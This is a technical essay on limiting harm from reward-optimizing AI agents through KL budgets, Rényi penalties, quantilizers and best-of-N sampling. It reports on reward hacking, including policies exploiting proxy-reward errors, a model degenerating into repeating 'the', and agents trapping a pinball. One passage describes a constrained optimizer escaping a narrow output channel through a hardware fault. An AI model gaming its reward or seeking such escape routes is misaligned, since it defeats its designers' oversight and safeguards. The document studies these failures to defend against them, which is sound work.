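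An agent can arrive at this policy without seeking harm for its own sake, if its proxy reward is slightly higher for harmful episodes and otherwise constant. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model of this kind, in which the base model produces a bad output with probability ε and the proxy reward mistakenly gives bad outputs a bonus of γ. With a KL penalty of λ per nat, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a bad output by exp(γ/λ). Raising the probability of a bad output from one in a million to 9.5% therefore requires a bonus of about 11.6λ. Under a fixed budget, any positive bonus is enough if the agent has no other way to increase its reward.

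Such an error is hard to notice beforehand. On samples from the base model, the mean squared error of the proxy reward in this example is ε(1 + γ)², or four in a million when ε is one in a million and γ is 1. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that if there are K kinds of bad output and experts label samples from the base model, even on the order of K/ε labels can fail to fix the problem. They instead sample more heavily from outputs that optimization could make common, and then about K log K labels are enough.

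Most proxy rewards also encourage useful behaviour, and the nats an agent uses on that leave fewer for harm. Real agents may therefore cause much less harm than the table allows. But that extra protection would come from the reward, and the KL budget was supposed to help when the reward is wrong.

### When the agent controls only part of the outcome

In a random environment, the agent may be unable to produce the reweighted distribution, because it can't control the environment's random outcomes. The true maximum is then lower than the table's figure.

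For example, an agent might run a chemical plant where an accident happens only if the agent opens a certain valve and a seal then fails. The reference policy opens the valve in one episode in 1,000, and the seal then fails one time in 1,000, so the base risk is one in a million. With a budget of 1 nat, the agent can open the valve in 22% of episodes (see the row for one in 1,000), so accidents happen in 0.022% of all episodes. With 10 nats, it can open the valve every time, and the accident rate is 0.1%. The general bound would allow accident rates of 9.5% with 1 nat and 76% with 10.

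The order of events matters a great deal. Suppose the seal fails first and the agent can see that it has. The agent can copy the reference until the seal fails and then always open the valve. This adds 6.9 nats in one episode out of 1,000, an average of 0.0069 nats per episode, and produces an accident rate of 0.1%. The general bound requires at least 0.0059 nats for that rate, so it is nearly tight here. A larger budget can't raise the rate further, because the agent can't make seals fail more often.

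A cap on the per-step divergences along every trajectory would help in this second case. At 1 nat, it would let the agent open the valve at most 22% of the time after a failure, so the accident rate would be at most 0.022%. The stricter cap doesn't help when harm depends on a single choice that comes up in every episode, because that choice uses the same number of nats each time.

Designers who can model the environment can calculate the true maximum. They give the agent a reward of 1 for the harm and 0 otherwise, solve the soft Bellman equation, and find the λ at which the best policy uses B nats. Without a model, they have to rely on the general bound.

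### Pinsker and Bretagnolle–Huber

Two simpler inequalities often stand in for the binary KL bound. Both limit the total variation distance, and therefore the increase in the probability of any event:

- Pinsker: h ≤ p + √(B/2)
- Bretagnolle–Huber: h ≤ p + √(1 − e^(−B))

Neither bound depends on how rare the harm is under the reference, so both are very loose for rare harms. This table uses a base risk of one in a million.

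| Budget (nats) | Binary KL | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0.10% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 22% | 31% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 71% | 80% |
| 5 | 41% | no limit | 99.7% |
| 10 | 76% | no limit | 99.998% |

Pinsker's inequality is uninformative from 2 nats upward, because its limit on the probability of harm reaches 100% there. *On f-Divergences* (2018) calculates that the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a lower limit than Pinsker's above 1.594 nats. At this base risk, the Bretagnolle–Huber limit stays below 100% until about 13.1 nats, close to the 13.8 nats at which harm can actually be certain, but it hardly restricts harm above a few nats.

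A designer who relied on Pinsker's inequality to keep this harm below one in a thousand would set a budget of two millionths of a nat, about 3,000 times smaller than necessary. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the inequality to the divergence in the opposite direction and explains that it is tight when two distributions differ evenly across the vocabulary and loose when the difference is concentrated on a few tokens. An agent that makes one rare outcome common is an extreme case of a concentrated difference.

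*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents a refined Pinsker inequality that is much tighter for small probabilities. For a very rare harm, it gives roughly h ≤ 2B, which is 1.2% at 0.006 nats and uninformative from half a nat upwards. The book also notes that inverting the binary KL numerically always gives a limit at least as tight as these approximations, so there is little reason to use the simpler formulas to set a budget, though they are convenient in proofs.

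All of this extends from yes-or-no harm to damage with a known maximum. Pinsker's inequality then limits the increase in average damage to the maximum times √(B/2). To extend the binary bound, we can add a coin toss to each episode, with a probability of heads equal to the damage as a fraction of the maximum, so 0.3 for an episode that does 30% of the maximum damage. The probability of heads over all episodes is then the average damage as a fraction of the maximum. The toss adds no KL because its odds depend on the damage in the same way under both policies. The first table therefore also gives the highest average damage for a given average under the reference, with both as fractions of the maximum. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses reductions of this kind, from general distributions to coins, to derive the refined Pinsker inequality and an improved Bretagnolle–Huber inequality.

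### Damage without a maximum

Financial losses, for example, may have no obvious maximum, so the bounds above don't apply. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality covers some of these cases. For damage D and any λ > 0,

E[D] under the agent ≤ λB + λ log( average of exp(D/λ) under the reference )

By the previous section's result, the second term is the highest value an agent can achieve when its reward is damage minus a penalty of λ per nat. The total penalty is at most λB, so adding λB back gives the inequality. This holds for every λ, so we can choose the λ that gives the lowest limit.

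How fast the limit grows with the budget depends on the upper tail of the damage under the reference. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) works out the main cases for rewards, and the same mathematics applies to damage. If the tail is no heavier than that of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a budget of B nats lets the average damage rise by at most σ√(2B), which is 1.4σ for 1 nat and 4.5σ for 10 nats. Somewhat heavier tails add a term proportional to B. Mroueh stresses that these limits depend only on the tail under the reference, so a better training algorithm can't exceed them.

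The average rises faster with an exponential tail. If losses under the reference follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, an agent with a budget of 1 nat can raise the average to 3.1, and one with 10 nats can raise it to 13.6. The Donsker–Varadhan limit is finite at every budget in both cases, so whether it is informative depends on how much damage the designers can tolerate. With a still heavier tail, the average of exp(D/λ) is infinite for every λ, so the inequality gives no limit for any budget above zero.

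### Catastrophic Goodhart

The same failure affects the reward an agent is trained on. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than every exponential. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite average, then some policy can reach any target average proxy reward, however high, with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

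Their proof constructs the policy. Choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of all trajectories with reward above t, in proportion, until they occur in a fraction c/t of episodes. Each of them earns more than t, so together they add at least c to the average reward. The KL this uses is at most about

(c/t) · log( 1 / P₀(U > t) )

As the threshold t increases, the KL stays near a constant for an exponential tail, because the logarithm grows in proportion to t. For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero.

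In this example, the proxy reward under the reference policy exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1, so its average is 1.5. Each row below describes a policy with an average proxy reward of about 150.

| Threshold t | Share of the agent's episodes above t | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.7 |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 0.0031 |
| 1 billion | 0.00001% | 0.0000045 |

If the reward were exponentially distributed with an average of 1, reaching an average of 150 would take about 144 nats.

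Meanwhile, the true value V barely changes if it is light-tailed, because the Donsker–Varadhan inequality then applies to it and its possible gain goes to zero along with the KL. For a normally distributed V, a policy that uses 0.0031 nats can improve the average by at most 0.08 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the proxy reward can go to infinity while the true value approaches a level no higher than the reference policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

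"Catastrophic" here means losing all the benefit of optimization. A tiny budget still can't make a very rare disaster likely, because the binary KL bound holds whatever the tail of the reward. A policy with a KL of 0.0031 nats can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to at most about 0.06%. The theorem matters for safety mainly because it shows that proxy reward and KL together are not enough to judge a policy. A policy with very high proxy reward and very low KL may appear to have learned efficiently when its true value has not improved at all.

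The first version of the theorem is about distributions of reward. The second is about policies in environments where transitions are deterministic and the return depends only on the final state, as when a language model writes a reply and a reward model scores it. The proof bounds the KL summed over the whole trajectory, so the result applies directly to an episode budget. If transitions were random, the highest rewards might depend on luck that the agent can't influence, and the construction could fail.

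### What a capped agent does with the rest of its budget

With a heavy-tailed reward and a cap of, for example, 10 nats, no best policy exists, because the agent can always get more reward by aiming for rarer and more extreme errors. This leaves almost all of the 10 nats for other uses, but Kwa and colleagues think the agent probably doesn't use them to improve the true value. In their toy model, an agent can adjust the quality of its normal responses, how often it exploits errors, and how extreme those errors are. Once most of the reward comes from errors, the agent gains more by making them more extreme than by improving quality, so it sacrifices quality to stay within the cap. This argument is informal, and they acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

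They also prove a more hopeful result. If the true value V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and the proxy reward has a continuous distribution, then the average true value grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, so a larger budget is better. But independence is a strong assumption, and it isn't enough for the error to be light-tailed and average zero at every level of V. In their counterexample, which meets both of these weaker conditions, V is normally distributed with variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. Selecting for ever higher proxy reward then brings the average true value back to zero, because the highest scores come from mediocre outcomes with large errors.

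### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues used two openly available reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens each. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. The scores were roughly normal for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on the chat model's text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a much less realistic reference than the chat model's text.

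Sampling reveals little about the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, but the chat model would produce it with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that produced it in 1% of episodes would use 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Catastrophic Goodhart is the opposite case, in which a policy gains a large reward for little KL divergence. However, they could search only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed.

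Kwa and colleagues tested this in training by adding an artificial error to the reward that grew very quickly with the number of times the word "the" appeared. They trained Pythia 1B on this reward, with a KL penalty that adjusted automatically towards a target KL divergence of 0.5. The model first wrote reasonable text with a few extra "the"s, but later wrote almost nothing except "the", and its proxy reward passed a billion. Clipping the reward would have prevented this. They recommend a bounded or light-tailed reward where possible, but warn that clipping can cause errors of its own. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards receives no extra penalty for losses beyond the clipping limit.

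A simulation drew N samples and kept the one with the highest proxy reward. The true value rose steadily with N when the error was normal. When the error was lognormal or Student-t, the true value rose at first, but in five of six cases it began to fall when N reached around 100 to 1,000. Those values of N correspond to KL divergences of 3.6 and 5.9 nats by the formula that Mroueh proves for this procedure, log N − (N − 1)/N.

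### Later replies

Later work supports the importance of tails but shows that the outcome also depends on how error and true value are related. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the goal and the measure. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it does damage. Catastrophic Goodhart resembles the weak form. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) drops the assumption that error and true value are independent. It gives an example of the strong form in which large errors tend to accompany low true value, so optimization drives the error to infinity and the true value to zero.

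Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence of order α > 1, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily:

D_α(P ‖ P₀) = ( 1/(α − 1) ) · log E[ (P(τ)/P₀(τ))^(α − 1) ]

where the average is over the agent's own episodes. As α approaches 1 this becomes the KL divergence. They prove that a cap on it keeps the average proxy reward finite for a wide class of heavy tails, those that fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some θ > 0, up to scale.

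The same change also greatly reduces the harm a budget permits. The data-processing inequality holds for Rényi divergences too. With α = 2 and a base risk of one in a million, capping the Rényi divergence at 1 nat limits the probability of harm to about 0.13%, compared with 9.5% for KL. A cap of 10 nats limits it to 15%, compared with 76% for KL.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a proxy reward that they made heavy-tailed by raising it to a high power. They used a stronger reward model's scores to approximate the true value. With a KL penalty, these scores rose and then collapsed as training continued, whereas with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 they mostly rose and levelled off. All runs used the same penalty weight, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL, so part of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty.

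A further experiment, this time with an unaltered reward, resolves one of the doubts about the earlier measurements. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to attack a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, with sequences of tokens that need not form meaningful text. Under the KL penalty, the distribution of rewards still developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. Rényi penalties reduced both effects. A reward model that looks light-tailed on ordinary samples can therefore still have a heavier tail that a search for high rewards will find.

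But their theorem limits only the proxy reward, and a finite proxy reward doesn't guarantee that true value is preserved. They show that keeping the best of n samples prevents the proxy reward from growing without limit, yet in the simulation by Kwa and colleagues the same procedure eventually lost most of the true value it had gained. As α goes to infinity, the Rényi divergence becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. Capping it gives the worst-case ratio limit, under which the probability of a harm is at most a fixed multiple of its base risk.

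## Theory: quantilizing whole episodes, which limits the worst-case probability ratio

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers in 2015 as an alternative to agents that maximize expected utility. A q-quantilizer ranks the options in a base distribution by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their base probabilities. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, suggests a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a human is to perform them. Here the options are whole trajectories, and the base distribution P₀ is the one the reference policy produces.

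For a language model that writes a text on its own, designers can build a quantilizer by repeated sampling. They find the score that a fraction q of the reference's texts exceed, then draw texts from the reference until one exceeds it, which takes 1/q draws on average.

### The same KL, much less harm

Let G be the set of best trajectories, with total probability q under the reference. The quantilizer's distribution is

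P(τ) = P₀(τ)/q if τ is in G, and 0 otherwise

(If one trajectory straddles the boundary of G, the quantilizer gives it just enough probability to make the total one.) No trajectory is more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference. So if c(τ) is the harm done on trajectory τ, and is never negative, then

Σ P(τ) c(τ) ≤ (1/q) Σ P₀(τ) c(τ)

because the inequality holds for every term of the sum. This is Taylor's guarantee. Designers don't need to know c, and c needs no maximum. The guarantee therefore covers heavy-tailed financial losses with a finite average, for which no KL budget above zero gives any limit.

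If a yes-or-no harm has probability p under the reference policy, its probability h under the quantilizer is at most p/q. MIRI applies this bound to an old worry that agents aiming for "good enough" might build a maximizer to do the job. A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to do this as the reference policy.

Every trajectory the quantilizer produces has a log ratio of log(1/q), so its KL divergence is log(1/q), or slightly less if a trajectory straddles the cutoff for the best fraction q. One nat corresponds to sampling from the best 37% of trajectories, and 10 nats to the best one in 22,000. With a base risk of one in a million, a 1-nat quantilizer causes the harm in at most 2.7 episodes per million, and a 10-nat quantilizer in at most 2.2% of episodes. An arbitrary policy can cause it in up to 9.5% of episodes at 1 nat and 76% at 10 nats.

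The gap arises because a quantilizer caps the probability ratio of every trajectory, while a KL limit caps only the average log ratio. The 1-nat policy that causes harm in 9.5% of episodes makes the harmful trajectories 95,000 times as likely as they are under the reference policy, while a 1-nat quantilizer can't make any trajectory more than 2.7 times as likely.

To keep the probability of this harm below one in a thousand, designers could allow a quantilizer 6.9 nats, but only 0.0059 nats under a general KL budget. At 13.8 nats, neither limit protects against the harm, and the harmful trajectories could make up the quantilizer's entire top fraction.

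The quantilizer gives up some proxy reward to limit the probability ratio. If reward is normally distributed under the reference, a 1-nat quantilizer raises the average by 1.0 standard deviations, while the best policy with the same KL raises it by 1.4. At 10 nats the increases are 4.1 and 4.5, so the loss is fairly small. For the heavy-tailed reward in the previous section, which exceeds x with probability 1/x³, a 10-nat quantilizer has an average proxy reward of 42, whereas a KL budget alone doesn't limit the average. The quantilizer's high scores may still be mostly error, so the ratio limit caps the harm without ensuring that the agent is useful.

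### Why no other policy does better

Suppose designers know only that the hidden cost of a trajectory is never negative and averages at most k under the reference policy. They want expected cost to be at most k/q for every such cost function. By Taylor's optimality theorem, no policy that meets this requirement earns more proxy reward than the q-quantilizer.

In the proof, an adversary chooses the cost function after seeing the policy. If the policy makes some trajectory τ* more than 1/q times as likely as the reference policy does, the adversary gives τ* a cost of k/P₀(τ*) and every other trajectory a cost of zero. The expected cost is then k under the reference policy but more than k/q under the agent's policy. Guaranteeing an expected cost of at most k/q therefore requires P(τ) ≤ P₀(τ)/q for every trajectory τ. The policy that maximizes expected proxy reward under these caps is the quantilizer,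 which raises the probability of the highest-reward trajectory to its cap, then the next highest, until the probabilities sum to one.

A comment in *Explained simply quantilizers* calls this theorem the important part of Taylor's work, since ordinary language-model training already penalizes moving away from a base policy. We can illustrate what the theorem adds with a hypothetical trading agent that picks one of three strategies in each episode. The reference policy picks the cautious strategy (proxy reward 0) in 90% of episodes, the bold one (proxy reward 5) in 9%, and the extreme one (proxy reward 10) in 1%. Hidden costs average 0.1 under the reference policy, but nobody knows which strategy causes them.

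| Policy | KL (nats) | Average proxy reward | Highest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Best policy under a 2.3-nat KL budget | 2.3 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Always the extreme strategy | 4.6 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The agent with a KL budget earns more proxy reward because it picks the extreme strategy in 56% of episodes, 56 times as often as the reference. If only that strategy carries the hidden cost, most of the gain disappears.

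The best q maximizes average proxy reward minus k/q. In this example, q = 0.1 is best for any k between 0.05 and 0.55, so designers need only a rough estimate of the hidden cost. Ryan Carey's post *When to use quantilization* describes the two extreme cases. If the proxy reward is the same for everything, departing from the reference can only make things worse, so the agent should imitate it. If there is no hidden cost, the agent should take the best option the reference ever takes.

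All this assumes that hidden effects are costs. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when they can also be benefits. The theorem still holds if hidden benefits are limited. If hidden benefits and hidden harms are both unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee, because the reference's decent average might depend on a huge hidden benefit in trajectories the quantilizer drops, which offsets a huge hidden harm in those it keeps. If harms are limited and benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or plain optimization. MIRI similarly warns that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

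### When harm adds up over states

In a random environment, an agent can't just sample from the best trajectories, because many of them are good partly through luck. It can still obey the worst-case ratio limit by tracking an allowance κ, which starts at 1/q. At each step it may choose any probabilities with π(a | s) ≤ κ π₀(a | s) for every action. After drawing an action, it divides κ by that action's ratio π(a | s)/π₀(a | s). The allowance never falls below 1, so the agent can always go back to copying the reference. The environment's probabilities cancel, as in the chain rule, so the ratio for the whole trajectory is the product of the action ratios and never exceeds 1/q.

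This limit can be stricter than necessary when the harm in an episode is a sum of separate harms, one for each state the agent visits. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, treats this case for finite MDPs. Let

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₙ γⁿ · Pr(the agent is in state s at step n)

be the agent's discounted occupancy of state s, and d₀(s) the reference's. Each state has a known reward R(s) and an unknown penalty C(s) ≥ 0, whose average under the reference is at most 1. A number η sets the scale of the penalty. The agent maximizes the average of R − ηC in the worst case over all such penalties, as if an adversary chose C. As in Taylor's proof, the adversary does most damage by putting the whole penalty on the state with the highest ratio of occupancies, so the agent maximizes

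Σₛ d(s) R(s) − η · maxₛ d(s)/d₀(s)

Kosoy calls the best policy "quantilal". Limiting occupancies is enough here because the expected penalty, Σₛ d(s) C(s), depends only on how often the agent visits each state, not on the order of the visits or which states occur together in one episode.

For example, suppose an agent makes 20 trades, and the reference policy buys or sells with equal probability each time. The state records the number of the trade and whether it was a purchase or a sale. An agent that always follows one fixed sequence visits each state in that sequence twice as often as the reference does, but is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely to produce the whole trajectory. If the total harm is the sum of the harms from individual trades, expected harm at most doubles, and a limit on trajectories would restrict the agent unnecessarily. But if the harm comes from one particular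 sequence of 20 trades, the agent can turn a one-in-a-million event into a certainty while no occupancy ratio exceeds 2. Designers could include the whole history in the state, which brings back the limit on trajectories, but then the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

A quantilal policy can be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and step. Any policy that also depends on the past can be replaced by one that, in each state at each step, takes each action as often as the original does there on average. The new policy visits each state at each step as often as the original, so it earns the same expected reward and has the same occupancy ratios. With discounting by γ, a similar average over steps gives a stationary policy, which ignores the step too. A quantilal policy may have to randomize, just as the trading agent above had to mix the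 bold and extreme strategies, whereas an ordinary MDP has an optimal policy that never randomizes.

Kosoy finds the policy by linear programming. The variables are the guaranteed value V and the occupancies φ(s, a) of state-action pairs. With T for the environment's transition probabilities and ζ for the distribution of the first state, the program is

maximize V subject to

- φ(s, a) ≥ 0, and all φ(s, a) sum to 1
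- Σₐ φ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) ζ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ T(s′ | s, a) φ(s, a) for every state s′
- φ(s, a) = 0 wherever d₀(s) = 0
- V ≤ Σₜ,ₐ R(t) φ(t, a) − η Σₐ φ(s, a)/d₀(s) for every state s with d₀(s) > 0, where t runs over all states

The second constraint makes the occupancies consistent with the environment. The last one appears once for each state where the adversary could put the penalty, so V is the agent's worst-case value. Dividing φ(s, a) by its sum over all actions in state s gives the policy. Kosoy proves that this yields an exact solution in polynomial time if the inputs are rational. A KL budget gives a convex but nonlinear problem, so the stricter limit on the probability ratio is easier to compute here. The program needs a list of all states and their transition probabilities, so it can't be used for language models.

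### Best-of-N sampling

The LessWrong reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But a closely related method, best-of-N sampling, is widely used. It draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward.

Best-of-N has a worst-case probability ratio of at most N. The chosen response can be harmful only if at least one of the N draws is harmful, which has probability at most N times the base risk p. This bound holds for any rule for choosing among the draws, however bad the proxy reward is. To approximate a quantilizer, designers can choose at random among the best k of the N draws. The draws contain Np harmful responses on average, and each is chosen with probability at most 1/k, so the probability of harm is at most Np/k.

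The previous section's formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N, log N − (N − 1)/N, is exact if no two responses tie, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the true value is never higher. If the reference policy causes some harm in one in a million episodes, best-of-N with N = 1,000 (5.9 nats) causes it in at most 0.1% of episodes. If we knew only that a policy's KL divergence was 5.9 nats, its harm probability could be as high as 48%.

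If reward is normally distributed, the best of 1,000 draws from the reference averages 3.2 standard deviations above the reference's mean, while a quantilizer with the same ratio limit averages 3.4. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that, in a model where true reward is normally distributed, even a perfect judge choosing among N draws gains at most √(2 log N) standard deviations. This equals the limit for a KL budget of log N nats.

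A larger N still makes best-of-N more likely to select a response whose proxy reward is mistakenly high. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that performance eventually falls as N grows. In an experiment on grade-school maths problems, accuracy rose with N and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N achieves the best possible result only when the target policy has a small worst-case probability ratio to the reference. If only the average ratio is small, best-of-N can fall short of that result.

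### Between the average and the worst case

One could also limit the average ratio over the agent's own episodes, A = E[P(τ)/P₀(τ)]. The chi-squared divergence is (A − 1)/2, in the convention used in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), and the Rényi divergence of order 2 is log A. Capping any one of the three therefore caps the others.

Best-of-N with N = 1,000 has a KL of 5.9 nats, a log average probability ratio of 6.2 and a log maximum ratio of 6.9. For the policy that reaches a 9.5% chance of harm with a KL of 1 nat, the log average and log maximum ratios are 9.1 and 11.5. A chi-squared limit would therefore rule out this policy unless the limit were very loose. A cap of B nats on the Rényi divergence of order α limits harm to roughly (p · eᴮ)^(1 − 1/α), which approaches the quantilizer's limit as α increases. The table gives the highest harm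 probability for a base risk of one in a million.

| What the cap applies to | 1 nat | 5 nats | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 9.5% | 41% | 76% |
| Rényi divergence, order 2 (chi-squared) | 0.13% | 1.2% | 15% |
| Rényi divergence, order 10 | 0.00098% | 0.036% | 3.2% |
| Log of the worst-case ratio | 0.00027% | 0.015% | 2.2% |

Chi-squared suits reward models because developers usually fit them by making errors small on average under the reference. If ε² is the mean squared error there, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

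| average error under the agent | ≤ √( A · ε² )

so a cap on A limits how far the proxy reward can mislead. In the previous section's example, a proxy reward that overrated one-in-a-million bad outputs had a mean squared error of only four in a million. The policy that produces them in 9.5% of episodes has A of about 9,000, which allows an average error of 0.19. That is exactly the error it makes. The 2025 paper on best-of-N proves that, up to a constant factor, no method of choosing responses can avoid a loss of this size in the worst case.

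The penalties also multiply the reference probabilities by different functions of reward. The multiplier is exponential under a KL penalty, linear with a floor at zero under a chi-squared penalty, and a step from 0 to 1/q for a quantilizer. Huang, Zhan and colleagues calculate that if rewards lie between 0 and R, the largest probability ratio can grow like exp(R/λ) under a KL penalty of weight λ. Adding a chi-squared penalty of the same weight reduces this to about 1 + R/λ. For R/λ = 10, that is 22,000 against about 11, up to constant factors. Some of the difference is because the combined penalty is stronger at the same weight. They keep the KL term so that no response's probability drops to zero, which lets them train the model directly on human preferences with a small change to a standard method. They prove that the result competes with any policy whose average ratio to the reference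 is modest, a guarantee that KL regularization alone lacks.

The 2025 paper applies chi-squared regularization when choosing among samples, with no further training. Its method provably avoids the decline that best-of-N shows at large N, and in the maths experiment its accuracy did not fall as the number of samples grew.

### The objection from bits

A LessWrong post argues that a quantilizer is just a perfect optimizer that can output only about log₂(1/q) bits, which is 14.4 bits when log(1/q) is 10 nats. If the base distribution runs random programs, a strategy that takes n bits to write down comes up with probability about 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q slightly smaller than that does at least as well as the strategy. Conversely, a list of about 2ⁿ pseudo-random draws from the base distribution probably contains one from the best 2⁻ⁿ fraction. Writing down its position takes about n bits,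 so an optimizer with that much output does at least as well as the quantilizer. MIRI researchers had already considered controlling a superintelligent system by restricting its outputs and were not satisfied with the idea, so the post concludes that quantilizers fail too.

The first half of the argument depends on the base distribution. People may almost never carry out a catastrophic plan even if it is easy to describe, so a model of human behaviour can give it far less probability than a distribution over random programs would. With such a base, an optimizer with two bits can choose the best of four human-like attempts, which is at most four times as risky as a single attempt.

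The second half shows only that the two agents earn similar reward. An optimizer choosing from a fixed list may pick the same trajectory every time, and that trajectory could contain all the hidden cost. If the list consists of fresh draws, the optimizer is doing best-of-N with N = 2ⁿ, and its harm probability is at most 2ⁿ times the base risk. So where the equivalence is exact enough to matter for safety, the optimizer also has the quantilizer's guarantee. The agents may also differ internally. A perfect optimizer behind a narrow output channel would benefit from finding another channel, such as a hardware fault, whereas a program that samples and ranks isn't searching for one.

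The objection is strong when the reference is bad at the task. Almost all random motor commands leave a humanoid robot twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer based on them needs a tiny q to make coffee. If useful behaviour appears in one reference episode in a trillion, the agent needs about 40 bits (28 nats) of KL divergence, and the guarantee then allows a harm to become a trillion times more likely.

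### Carey's experiments

Carey's 2019 paper was an early test of quantilizers on tasks with a deliberately flawed proxy reward. In Mountain Car, where a car should reach a finish line quickly, the proxy was how far right the car was. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot should move forward, it was how far the robot leaned. In Video Pinball, it was the game's score. A player can raise that score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, and Carey counted this trick as a hidden cost. The demonstrations for the three tasks were 901, 3,835 and 380 episodes of human play, respectively. For each q tested, from 0.5 down to 0.01, Carey trained a neural network to imitate the top-scoring fraction q of the demonstrations.

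In all three tasks, standard reinforcement learning agents earned high proxy reward but low true reward, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The theory gave a guarantee only for Video Pinball, because the hidden effect there could lower the true reward but not raise it.

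Carey points out that the theorems apply to exact quantilizers, while these networks only approximated the target distribution from a sample of demonstrations. The top 1% of the Video Pinball data is about four episodes, and training a network on so few doesn't guarantee that its probability ratios stay below 100.

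## Theory: per-step limits, trust regions and episode length

Designers can rarely rank whole episodes, but they can easily compare the agent with the reference policy at a single step. For a language model, this means comparing two lists of token probabilities. By the chain rule, the divergences at each step add up over the episode, so a per-step limit allows a larger total in a longer episode. A limit of 0.01 nats per step allows up to 10 nats in an episode of 1,000 steps and 1,000 nats in one of 100,000.

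### How small departures add up

Suppose an agent approves or rejects loan applications, and the reference policy approves each one with probability 0.5. A cap of 0.01 nats per decision lets the agent approve 57.1% of them. A single decision gives little evidence of this bias, but over 1,000 decisions the agent averages 571 approvals, and the reference approves at least that many in only about four episodes per million.

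The table compares this cap with a budget of 10 nats for the whole episode, spread evenly over the decisions.

| Limit | Average approvals in 1,000 decisions | Average approvals in 100,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None needed (reference policy) | 500 | 50,000 |
| 0.01 nats per decision | 571 (4.5 standard deviations higher) | 57,059 (45 standard deviations higher) |
| 10 nats per episode | 571 (4.5 standard deviations higher) | 50,707 (4.5 standard deviations higher) |

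With a fixed total, the agent's average stays within 4.5 standard deviations of the reference's, however long the episode is. This is the σ√(2B) limit from the discussion of damage without a maximum. Under the per-step cap, the gap keeps growing as the episode gets longer.

The fixed KL total leaves less for each step of a longer task. In the longer episode the agent can approve only 50.7% of applications, so its influence on each decision is a tenth of what it was. If the task requires the agent to do better than the reference at every step, it will hardly improve on the reference. The loss is smaller when only a few steps matter, as in the earlier door example, because the agent can save its budget for those steps.

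A per-step cap prevents sudden departures from the reference. If a decision includes a ruinous option that the reference takes one time in a million, a cap of 0.01 nats limits the agent to taking it at most 0.16% of the time. But if all 1,000 decisions in an episode include such an option, the agent can take one at least once in 79% of episodes, compared with 0.1% for the reference.

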